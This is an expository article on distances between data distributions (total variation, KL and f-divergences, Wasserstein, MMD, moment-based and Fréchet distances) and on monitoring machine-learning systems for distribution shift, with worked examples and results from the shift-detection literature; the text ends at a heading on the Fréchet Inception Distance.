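# Measuring how far apart two environments are: mean-difference distances, KL divergence and other distribution distances

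## What a distance between two environments measures

A distance between two environments is a number that measures how much the situations a system encounters in one differ from those it encounters in the other. People need this number when they train or test a system under one set of conditions and use it under another. For example, a driving system may be tested in California and sold in Norway, or a diagnostic model may be fitted to last year's patients and used on this year's. The difference is usually called distribution shift, and statisticians had ways to measure it long before machine-learning engineers adopted them. Alfréd Rényi introduced one of the two main families of measures in 1961, and Alfred Müller gave the other its usual name, integral probability metrics, in 1997.

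### An environment as a distribution

An environment is a source of situations for a system, such as camera frames, patient records or user prompts. A probability distribution describes an environment by specifying how often each kind of situation occurs. Research on learning across several environments uses the same description. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) gives each environment its own probability distribution over the data, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) treats the data from one environment as independent draws from that environment's distribution. P denotes the environment where the system is trained or tested, and Q the one where people use it. Engineers never have P or Q itself, only a finite sample of situations from each.

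An environment can be a period of time. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor in August on the previous year's chest X-rays (P), then runs it in January on the last week's X-rays (Q). The clinic and the software are the same, but the season is different. An environment can also be a set of exam questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution over question difficulty. If two models do equally well on easy questions but very differently on hard ones, a benchmark full of easy questions shows them nearly tied, even though they differ plainly on the mix of questions the evaluator cares about.

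The choice of Q also determines which population a test result applies to. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the deployment distribution defines that population for a deployed system. In the paper's example, developers of automated driving specify an operational design domain, meaning the geography, weather, roads and traffic in which the system is meant to work. A conclusion about any wider domain needs further evidence.

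A distribution over single situations carries no information about their order, so ten rainy hours in a row and ten scattered through a month can look identical. Where order matters, each situation has to be a whole episode. Environments also change over time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) allows for this by using a sequence of distributions, one for each time step after deployment, and comparing each with a fixed source distribution.

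### Different, how different, and whether it matters

Someone who asks how far apart P and Q are may want to know whether they differ at all, how much they differ, or whether the system will do worse in Q.

A two-sample test, which decides whether two samples are compatible with a single source, addresses the first question. Real environments nearly always differ, and a large enough sample will usually show it, so learning only that they differ is not very informative. A distance addresses the second question, and its value depends on which distance one picks. The answer to the third question depends on the system as well as on P and Q. For the same pair of environments, a classifier that relies on brightness may fail at night where one that relies on outlines does not. A distance computed without reference to the system is the same for both classifiers, so it can at most bound the loss in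 performance, and only under further assumptions.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, treat these goals separately. They aimed to detect a shift from as few examples as possible, characterise it, and give some guidance on whether it is harmful, but they focused mostly on detection, which required no labels from Q. To assess harm, they proposed obtaining the correct answers for the situations that a classifier most confidently assigns to Q, then checking the model's accuracy on them. They considered harm because distributions shift constantly in practice and many of the shifts are benign, even though a shift can in principle do unlimited damage.

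Later work on monitoring often skips the distance and addresses the third question directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* defines a harmful shift as one that causes an excessive loss of performance, so it tests a hypothesis about the model's average loss. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) want an alarm that sounds when the inputs have changed and the model does worse, but not when the model still does well despite the change. A monitor based only on a distance would sound in both cases.

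How closely the size of a shift is related to the harm it does has to be measured, and a result from one system may not hold for another. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe engineers who track drift in a model's inputs as a stand-in for lost performance, even though the two are only weakly correlated. They note that a database fault blanking out a whole group of columns might have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating one other column may badly hurt its performance. By contrast, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that natural shifts between the prompts used to tune a language model and its users' prompts do correlate with worse performance after deployment.

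### Kinds of shift

Many situations come with a correct answer, so that P is a joint distribution over an input x and a label y. There are two ways to factor it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y given x) = p(y) p(x given y)

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the first factorisation and lets y stay random even when x is known, which allows for noisy labels and hidden causes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the standard types of shift by holding one factor fixed while another changes.

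- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same.
- Label shift: the frequencies of the labels change, while the inputs that go with each label keep their distribution.
- A changed input-output relation, or concept shift: the probability of a label given the input changes, in the strict definition with the distribution of inputs unchanged.

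*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A pneumonia outbreak is an example of label shift, since it makes the disease more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray.

The types of shift are easier to define than to tell apart in data. Lipton and colleagues consider predicting pneumonia when the only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, and 10% of everyone else. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999), or about 0.9%. If 5% have it, the probability is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. This is 36 times higher, even though pneumonia patients are just as likely to cough as before. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would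 have kept the 0.9% estimate.

Leest and colleagues measured how much error the wrong assumption about a shift causes. They trained a model to predict which customers of a music streaming service would stop renewing, then lowered the customers' recorded activity in two ways. The first gave less active users more weight, which represents a real change in the population. The second set the activity columns to zero for a random half of the rows, as a failed database join would. They then used two methods to estimate the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) without labels from the new data. One method reweights old labelled customers to match the new inputs, and is correct if the shift is covariate shift. The other pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old labels, and is correct if only the recording changed. After the population change,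 the reweighting method was off by 0.01 on average and the pairing method by 0.41. After the failed join, reweighting was off by 0.16 and pairing by 0.05. When both changes happened together, both reweighting (0.11) and pairing (0.36) did worse than assuming that the score had not changed (0.06).

Labels from Q are often late or missing, so most people compute distances on inputs alone. These distances are all zero when the relation between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same, no matter how badly the system now performs.

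### Expectation, density, support and total variation

For example, a camera might record in only two situations, day and night. Under P, 90% of frames are daytime and 10% are night. Under Q, 60% are daytime and 40% are night.

The expectation of a function f under P, written E_P f, is the average of f over situations, weighted by their probabilities under P. If f equals 1 at night and 0 by day, then E_P f = 0.1 and E_Q f = 0.4.

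For a continuous quantity, such as brightness, any single exact value has probability zero. A density p(x) instead gives probability per unit of x, and the area under p between two values is the probability that x falls between them. In the camera example, p(x) is the probability of x itself.

The support of an environment is the set of situations it can produce. Lipton and colleagues point out that predicting well in Q using data from P is impossible in general, because the two may not share support. Their method requires that every label that occurs in Q also occurs in P.

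Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

"Sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if none is largest. In the discrete case, a sum replaces the integral. For the camera, the event "night" gives |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.3, and no other event gives a larger difference. Total variation is 0 when the environments are identical and 1 when some event is certain in one and has probability zero in the other.

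### Two families of distances

One way to compare P and Q is to choose a class F of functions, average each function in both environments, and report the largest gap:

d_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P f − E_Q f|

*Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) describes a mean-difference distance as the largest difference between two environments in the expected value of any function from a class F. The distance depends on the choice of F. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) lists the choices that produce the best-known distances.

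| Distance | Functions in the class F |
|---|---|
| Total variation | All functions with values between 0 and 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | All functions whose values at two situations differ by no more than the distance between those situations |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | All functions of size at most 1 in the space that a kernel defines, a kernel being a function that scores how similar two situations are |
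| Kolmogorov distance | All functions that equal 1 up to some threshold and 0 above it |

The functions used for total variation can jump from 0 to 1 between two almost identical situations, so the gap can come from any event. Those used for the Wasserstein distance can change by at most the distance between the two situations. If day and night frames lie 5 units apart, the best such function is 0 by day and 5 at night, and the gap is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Turning P into Q also gives 1.5, because it means moving 0.3 of the probability over a distance of 5. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the two calculations agree in general, which is why people describe the Wasserstein distance as the least average distance that probability has to be moved.

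F can be too small to distinguish different environments. If it contains only f(x) = x, the distance is the difference in means, which is zero for any two environments with the same mean. *Semi-Nonparametric Estimation of Distribution Divergence in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) cites the result that P and Q are identical exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both, so a class containing all of those functions gives zero only for identical environments. F can also be too large. If it contains every function, we can take any function whose averages under P and Q differ and scale it up without limit, so the distance between any two different environments is infinite.

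The second family uses the density ratio, which is how many times more probable a situation is in one environment than in the other. An f-divergence passes this ratio through a convex function φ and averages the result:

D_φ(P, Q) = E_Q [ φ( p(x) / q(x) ) ], with φ(1) = 0

The ratio averages to 1 under Q, provided that P gives no probability to events that have zero probability under Q. Because φ is convex, the average of φ is then at least φ(1), so an f-divergence is never negative. The choice φ(t) = t log t gives KL divergence, (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and (√t − 1)² gives a version of the Hellinger distance. When P gives positive probability to events that have zero probability under Q, the ratio has no finite value there, and some f-divergences, including KL divergence, become infinite.

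Choosing φ(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation again. For the camera, the ratios are 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 by day and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 at night. Applying φ to them gives 0.25 and 0.375, and the average under Q is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.3, the same value as from comparing events.

### Where the families meet

Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, total variation is the only distance that belongs to both families, up to a constant multiplier.

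The proof uses two properties of every mean-difference distance. It is symmetric, so d_F(P, Q) equals d_F(Q, P), and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two environments is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. An f-divergence that coincides with such a distance must have both properties. Only a φ made of two straight lines that meet at t = 1 meets that requirement, and averaging such a φ gives total variation multiplied by the difference between the two slopes. If the slopes are equal, the distance is zero for every pair of environments, which is one of the trivial cases. The other is the class of all functions, for which the distance between any two different environments is infinite.

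KL divergence is therefore not the largest gap in averages over any class of functions. A statement such as "no function of this kind differs by more than 0.1 between the test bench and the field" requires a mean-difference distance, or an inequality that bounds one using the KL divergence. Sriperumbudur and colleagues derive such inequalities by using the Wasserstein distance and MMD to bound total variation from below, then extending those bounds to KL divergence.

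The families also differ in whether they account for how close situations are to one another. An f-divergence does not, because its density ratio compares P and Q at the same situation. If P always produces 0 and Q always produces 0.01, total variation is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. If Q always produces 100 instead, total variation is still 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 100. MMD also depends on closeness, and the kernel determines how much. This dependence is useful only if the chosen notion of closeness is meaningful for the system. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign barely changes the raw pixels, but it can change how a vision system classifies the sign.

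Total variation belongs to both families, but it is awkward to estimate from samples. Two samples from the same continuous distribution share no exact values, so if each sample is treated as a distribution, the total variation between them is 1, however large the samples are. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the corresponding sample estimates of MMD, and of the Wasserstein distance on a bounded space, converge to the true values. Total variation is therefore most useful as a definition and as a link between other measures.

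Published total variation distances can be compared directly only if they use the same scale. The version defined above runs from 0 to 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues let the functions in the definition range from −1 to 1, which doubles every value and makes the maximum 2.

### Three toy comparisons

Three invented pairs of environments show how the measures differ and are simple enough to calculate exactly. In each pair, a situation is a single number, and P is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

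| Name | Q | Total variation | Event with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1 | about 0.197 | x is above 0.25 |
| Reshaped | +1 or −1, each with probability ½ | 1 | x is exactly +1 or −1 |
| Rare new inputs | P with probability 0.999, the value 10 with probability 0.001 | 0.001 | x is exactly 10 |

In "shifted", the two bell curves cross at 0.25, halfway between their means. Values above that point have probability 0.4013 under P and 0.5987 under Q, and the difference is the total variation.

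"Reshaped" has the same mean and variance as P, but total variation is at its maximum because "Reshaped" puts all its probability on two exact values, and a normal distribution gives any such pair probability zero. This maximum does not show whether the change is harmful. For example, a system that fails whenever x is more than 2 away from zero fails in about 4.6% of situations under P and in none under Q.

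"Rare new inputs" has a total variation of only 0.001, so no failure rate can rise by more than one situation in a thousand. Whether that is small enough depends on the number of situations and how bad a failure is. Over a million independent situations, Q produces the value 10 about a thousand times, and a sample from P would in practice never contain anything like it.

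## Choosing what to sample and how to represent it

In the toy comparisons, each situation was already a single number. With a month of chat logs or driving footage, someone first has to decide what counts as one situation and which numbers represent it. Either choice can change the distance from 0 to its maximum, even if the environments stay the same.

### What counts as one situation

For a chatbot, one situation can be a message, a conversation or a user's whole history. Suppose two services each have half their messages about cooking and half about chemistry, and every conversation has two messages. On one service, both messages in a conversation always share a topic, while on the other, every conversation has one message on each topic. The total variation distance between the services is 0 when comparing the topics of single messages and 1 when comparing the pairs of topics in conversations.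 An evaluator who worries about users reaching a dangerous request in small steps needs to compare whole conversations, because each step may look ordinary.

For an agent, meaning a system that acts over many steps, the unit is often a whole trajectory: a first state s₀, an action a₀, the next state s₁, and so on. Its probability under P is

p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ given s₀) × p(s₁ given s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ given s₁) × …

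where π is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. If the agent follows the same policy in P and Q, the π factors cancel in the density ratio, and only factors that belong to the environments remain. The distance still depends on the policy, because the policy affects how often each trajectory occurs.

The distance between trajectories depends on the policy as well as the environments. For example, suppose buildings P and Q are identical except for one corridor, which is lit in P and dark in Q. If a delivery robot enters that corridor in 10% of its episodes, the total variation distance between its trajectories in P and in Q is 0.1. If it enters in half of them, the distance is 0.5, and if it never enters, the distance is 0. A difference in policy can also create a distance when the environment is the same. In a single building, a robot that enters the corridor in 10% of episodes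 and one that enters in 50% produce trajectories at least 0.4 apart. Evaluators therefore have to run one fixed policy in both environments, or report which policy produced each sample. Retraining the agent changes the policy, so a distance measured earlier may no longer hold.

Most formulas also assume independent draws, but repeated draws from one user, patient or episode are not independent. If a sample contains n situations in groups of m, and situations in the same group have correlation ρ, its average is only as precise as one from n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent situations. For example, 4,000 images in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5 give an average only as precise as one from 1,600 independent images. An analyst who treats all 4,000 as independent will overestimate that precision and report differences that are not there.

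In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with mammograms, because each exam consists of four images. They kept one exam per patient and sampled whole exams. To see how large a distance arises by chance, they also shuffled whole exams, rather than single images, between the two samples. The same approach works when situations are grouped by user or by an agent's episode.

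The time window also matters. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital records, uses a rolling window of 14 days, partly because the average stay was just under two weeks. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) split 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol into 50 consecutive blocks. All their tests spiked at one block that came before any of the changes they had introduced. They attribute the spike to where the block's boundary fell in the daily traffic pattern.

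### How a representation can hide a shift

The usual representations are raw features (pixels or table columns), an embedding from a general-purpose network, and the outputs of the system under test. The system's internal activations are another option. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* prefers a language model's own representation of a prompt because a separate embedding model may not match how the language model processes text.

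For f-divergences, a theorem limits what any of these can do. Let T be the function that turns a situation into its representation, and let P_T and Q_T be the distributions of T(x) when x comes from P and from Q. The data-processing inequality states that

D_φ(P_T, Q_T) ≤ D_φ(P, Q)

Passing both samples through the same function T cannot increase an f-divergence. When T sends several situations to the same value, the density ratio at that value is the average, under Q, of those situations' ratios. Because φ is convex, φ of an average is at most the average of φ. If T sends no two situations to the same value, the divergence stays the same.

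Suppose an embedding registers whether a road surface is shiny, and so cannot separate wet roads from icy ones.

| Road | P | Q | Density ratio p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Wet | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Icy | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Shiny (wet or icy) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

Before the embedding, total variation is 0.06 and the KL divergence of P from Q is 0.06 × ln 4, or about 0.083 nats. After it, both are 0. A car that crashes only on ice would crash four times as often in Q, but we couldn't learn why from this representation, however much data we collected.

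Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculated that they would be very rare unless someone was trying to cause them. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built some in networks that read chest X-rays. In two of them, they altered the internal activations just enough to raise every output by a fixed amount. The two larger amounts made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and a monitor on the outputs raised an alarm in all four cases. A monitor on the activations, which kept only the 64 directions in which they normally vary most, raised no alarms.

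The inequality does not hold in general for the Wasserstein distance or MMD. For example, multiplying every number in an embedding by 10 multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 10 but leaves every f-divergence unchanged. Wasserstein distances from two different embeddings are therefore not comparable, and the Fréchet distance has the same problem.

### When an irrelevant difference dominates

A representation can also keep too much detail. If every benchmark prompt ends with a line break and no user's prompt does, the total variation distance between the raw texts is 1, even though the line break has no effect on a chatbot that strips trailing whitespace from its input. Since 1 is the maximum, a change in what people ask about could not raise the distance further.

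Pullu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested each column of the Trendyol data separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which uses the Kolmogorov distance between two samples. Two columns held identifiers, one of them with about 5.9 million distinct values. The reference sample and the later blocks contained different identifiers, which gave a distance of about 0.20 whether or not anything had changed. The column they had deliberately altered gave about 0.06. The test raised an alarm at every block, so its alarms were uninformative. They have not yet established whether the number of distinct values or the way they drew the rows caused the problem, but they suggest either matching the sampling or dropping the identifiers.

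Badea and colleagues give the clearest example of a monitor detecting a real change that could not affect predictions. The last layer of their chest X-ray classifiers combines 1,024 activations linearly into 18 outputs, so some changes to the activations cancel out. They added such changes in three sizes to the activations of two classifiers, and no output moved by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The monitor on activations raised an alarm in all six cases, and the monitor on outputs raised none.

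DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a data-checking library, describes monitoring a classifier's outputs by tracking how uncertain its predictions are. Such monitoring doesn't flag a lighting change that leaves the predictions unchanged, but it also misses inputs that the classifier gets wrong with full confidence.

One can check a text embedding before relying on it. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) uses language models to rewrite texts, measures how far each rewrite moves in an embedding, and compares this with people's ratings of the rewrite's quality. If changing only the wording of a text moves it far in the embedding, the measured distance between two groups of users who ask for the same things in different styles will be large.

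### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Distances computed only on inputs cannot detect a change in which answers are right for those inputs, however the inputs are represented. Suppose a moderation team bans a kind of post that it used to allow, and the same posts keep arriving. The system's outputs also stay the same, because it computes them from those posts, so comparing outputs doesn't reveal that more of its predictions are now wrong.

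Pullu and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated data streams from five families, in which the relation between inputs and class changes but the distribution of inputs does not. Tests on single input columns detected nothing in four families, and the researchers attribute the detections in the fifth to an artefact of the generator. Kernel and projection tests on the inputs and correct class together detected the change in all five. The researchers acknowledge that these tests may have detected a change in how common each class is, the changed relation, or both. They recommend adding either outcomes or the model's predictions to the monitored data, but only outcomes can help with this kind of change.

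Even with labels, a small change can go undetected. In one test, an invented label was added to the Trendyol table and some of its values were flipped. When 5% to 10% of the labels were flipped, an approximate form of MMD raised an alarm on 80% of the affected blocks and 3% of the unaffected ones. When fewer than 0.6% were flipped, it detected none of the affected blocks, although each block held about 2.75 million rows.

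### The "Failing Loudly" study

*Failing Loudly*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, became a standard reference for these choices because it crossed many representations with several tests. Rabanser and colleagues worked with two image collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They simulated ten shifts:

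- Gaussian noise at three strengths
- rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to fool a classifier
- the removal of images from one class
- a medium image transformation combined with that removal
- a medium image transformation on images from one class only

Most of these affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The samples from Q ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

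They reduced each image to 32 numbers in four ways: principal component analysis, a sparse random projection, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) with and without training. They also tried raw pixels, the ten class probabilities from an image classifier, and that classifier's single predicted class. When a representation had several numbers, they ran either one MMD test on all the numbers together or a separate KS test on each, using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. They used a chi-squared test for the predicted classes. They also trained a classifier to tell P from Q and checked whether it did better than chance. Each figure below is the share of simulated shifts detected, averaged over both collections and five random splits.

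| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
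| Classifier trained to tell P from Q | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

KS tests on the ten class probabilities detected most overall, more than tests on the pixels. The probabilities are computed from the pixels, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot increase the divergence between P and Q. But a test has only samples from P and Q, and a representation that loses some of the difference can still make the rest easier to detect. With 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to about 0.000016, whereas with ten probabilities it is 0.005.

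The detection rates behind these averages varied widely. With 1,000 images, the winning combination detected 87% of the strong noise shifts, 83% of the adversarial ones, 40% of the class removals and 10% of the weak noise shifts. Its overall detection rate was 54% when a shift affected a tenth of the images and 84% when it affected all of them. A different set of shifts would have changed the averages and possibly the winner.

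The tests also found a shift that nobody had introduced deliberately, between MNIST's official training and test sets. The sets differ partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference was statistically significant but did not harm the classifier. The main criticism in the published NeurIPS (2019) decision was that the paper made no comparison with methods other than two-sample tests.

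### What later work confirms and corrects

Pullu and colleagues reproduced three of the combinations: KS on pixels, KS on random projections, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, though one result for random projections differed by 0.137 for reasons they could not fully explain. They did not rerun the best-performing combination.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) summarizes the 2019 finding as showing that two-sample tests work well on learned representations. The results depend heavily on which representation is used. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the best combination from 2019, which tests the classifier's outputs, with MMD on image embeddings, using X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. When the frequency of a disease changed, testing the outputs worked better, and testing the embeddings detected fewer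 than half of the shifts on average. When the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients changed, testing the outputs detected fewer than 5% of the shifts. When the mammography scanner changed, with 250 exams, testing the outputs detected 25% of the shifts, while testing the embeddings detected at least 80% for every trained network.

A likely reason for the disagreement with the 2019 results is that heavy noise, rotation and adversarial changes disturb a classifier's predictions, whereas a change in patients' sex may hardly affect them. How the embedding network was trained also mattered. Tests using self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, detected an average of 85% of the sex-ratio shifts with 250 test images and all of them with 1,000. The diagnostic classifier's internal features did worse, probably because training had fitted them to the diagnosis. A self-supervised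 network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well as one trained on medical images, so a hospital doesn't need to train its own.

Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run both tests and correct for multiple testing. For nearly every shift they tried, the combination had a detection rate above 80% with 1,000 test images. The false alarm rate mostly stayed near the intended 5%.

The best test to pair with a representation is less settled. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tried several pairings on synthetic shifts and chose classifier outputs with MMD, a pairing that did poorly in *Failing Loudly* (2019). On retinal images, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) got the best results from a classifier trained to tell the samples apart, which was among the weakest methods on small samples in *Failing Loudly*.

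## Comparing means and other moments

Once every situation is a list of numbers, or features, the simplest way to compare two environments is to compare the averages. Let μ_P and μ_Q be the lists of feature means under P and Q. The raw mean distance is the length of the difference between them:

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖ = √( sum over features j of (μ_P,j − μ_Q,j)² )

The Euclidean distance between two environments' mean feature vectors is a mean-difference distance. Its class F contains every weighted sum of the features in which the squared weights add up to at most 1. The weighted sum whose mean differs most between the environments gives the most weight to the features whose means differ most, so an analyst can see which features account for the distance.

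### Raw and standardised differences

The raw distance depends on units. If a car records temperature in degrees and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of two degrees adds more to the distance than the difference between full darkness and full light. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation removes the units. For a single feature, the result is Cohen's d, the number of standard deviations between the two means. Cohen's d is 0.5 in the "shifted" comparison.

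When features are correlated, the usual standardised version is the Mahalanobis distance:

√( (μ_P − μ_Q)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_P − μ_Q) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Differences count for more in directions where situations vary little. Taking Σ from P alone keeps the scale fixed while Q changes from month to month. Computing the distance requires the inverse of Σ, which does not exist if Σ is estimated from fewer situations than features.

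### Why identical environments can look far apart

A sample mean differs from the true mean by chance. For one feature, with n situations from P and m from Q, the difference between the two sample means has standard error

√( σ_P² / n + σ_Q² / m )

where σ_P² and σ_Q² are the variances. With variance 1 and 100 situations on each side, this is about 0.14. A true difference of 0.5 is then three and a half standard errors, and an analyst would probably notice it.

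With many features, the chance differences add up instead of cancelling, because the distance squares each one. If x̄ and ȳ are the sample means, the expected squared distance is

E ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P) / n + tr(Σ_Q) / m

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the feature variances. The last two terms are an upward bias, which remains even when P and Q are identical.

The bias is large for ordinary embeddings. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) represents each image by 768 numbers from DINOv2-base, a self-supervised image network. Suppose that 768 features are independent with variance 1, and that we draw 100 situations from each of two identical environments. The expected squared distance between the sample means is 768 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 15.36, although the true distance is 0. If the features are normal, the standard deviation of the squared distance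 across repeated samples is only about 0.8. An analyst who repeats the measurement on fresh samples will therefore get nearly the same number, and may mistake that consistency for evidence of a real difference.

The bias is inversely proportional to the sample size, falling to about 1.5 with 1,000 situations from each environment and 0.15 with 10,000. So if one hospital supplies 100 scans and another 10,000, the first will tend to look further from the training data just because it sent fewer scans.

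The correction is to estimate the bias from the samples and subtract it:

corrected squared distance = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² − tr(S_P) / n − tr(S_Q) / m

S_P and S_Q are the sample covariance matrices, computed with n − 1 and m − 1 in the denominator. The corrected value is right on average, so for identical environments it is negative about half the time. Replacing negative values with 0 brings back some of the bias, so it is better to leave them as they are.

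The correction removes the bias but not the noise, so the corrected value in the example still varies by about 0.8. A difference of 0.5 in a single feature adds only 0.25 to the squared distance, which is easy to miss among 768 features, although a test on that feature alone would probably find it. A difference of 0.1 in every feature adds 7.68, which is easy to detect.

### Adding variances and covariances

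Two environments can have equal means and still pose very different risks. Suppose glare on a camera is normally distributed with mean 0 in both environments, but its standard deviation is 1 in P and 2 in Q. If the camera fails when glare exceeds 3, it fails in 0.13% of frames under P and 6.7% under Q.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices. Baochen Sun, Jiashi Feng and Kate Saenko introduced it in 2016 as a way to adapt a model to a new environment. In the version for neural networks, the distance is

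CORAL(P, Q) = ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖_F² / (4d²)

where d is the number of features and ‖·‖_F² adds up the squares of all the entries in a matrix. CORAL leaves out the means, so it gives 0 for the "shifted" comparison.

Estimating covariances takes much more data than estimating means. With 768 features, a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. If two identical environments have independent standard normal features and 100 situations are sampled from each, the expected squared distance between their sample covariance matrices, ‖S_P − S_Q‖_F², is about 11,900. A real change that doubled the standard deviation of every feature would contribute 6,912 to this distance.

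Central moment discrepancy (CMD) goes beyond the second moment but drops the covariances. Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020), in *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, give it for features scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

CMD(P, Q) = ‖c₁(P) − c₁(Q)‖ + ‖c₂(P) − c₂(Q)‖ + … + ‖c_m(P) − c_m(Q)‖

The list c₁ holds the feature means. For higher j, c_j holds the average of (feature − its mean)ʲ for each feature, so c₂ holds the variances and c₃ measures how lopsided each feature's distribution is. The usual choice is m = 5, which means comparing 3,840 numbers for 768 features.

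Comparing raw moments can count a single change several times. "Shifted" is just P moved by 0.5, but the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ differ between the two by 0.5, 0.25, 1.625 and 1.5625. Zellinger (2020), in *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation*, calls this "mean over-penalization". Subtracting the mean before taking the higher powers avoids it. The means still differ by 0.5, but the second, third and fourth central moments are equal.

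Because CMD treats each feature separately, it can't detect a change in how features occur together. For example, suppose half of all drives are at night and half are in rain, in both P and Q. In P the two are independent, but in Q it rains on every night drive and never during the day. CMD is 0, but the total variation distance is 0.5, and rainy night drives are twice as common in Q. CORAL does detect this change, because the covariance between night and rain rises from 0 to 0.25.

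### The Fréchet distance between fitted Gaussians

The Fréchet distance combines means and covariances in one number. An analyst fits a multivariate normal distribution, or Gaussian, to each sample and computes

FD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½ )

For a single feature this reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², so the glare example gives 0 + 1 = 1. When P and Q are both normal, the formula equals the minimum average squared distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. For other distributions with the same means and covariances, that minimum can be higher but never lower, so a small value from the formula doesn't guarantee that the minimum is small.

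The table applies the formula to the three toy comparisons. Under P the variance is 1 and the fourth central moment is 3.

| Q | Difference in means | Variance of Q | Fréchet distance | Fourth central moment of Q | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.197 |
| Reshaped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare new inputs | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.0024 | 13.0 | 0.001 |

In "rare new inputs", one situation in a thousand more than quadruples the fourth moment. This sensitivity to extreme values also makes high moments hard to estimate. With 100 situations from P, the standard error is 0.1 for the mean and about 1 for the fourth central moment. Reducing the fourth moment's standard error to 0.1 takes about 9,600 situations. A sample of 100 from Q also has less than a one-in-ten chance of containing the value 10.

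### The Fréchet Inception Distance and its critics

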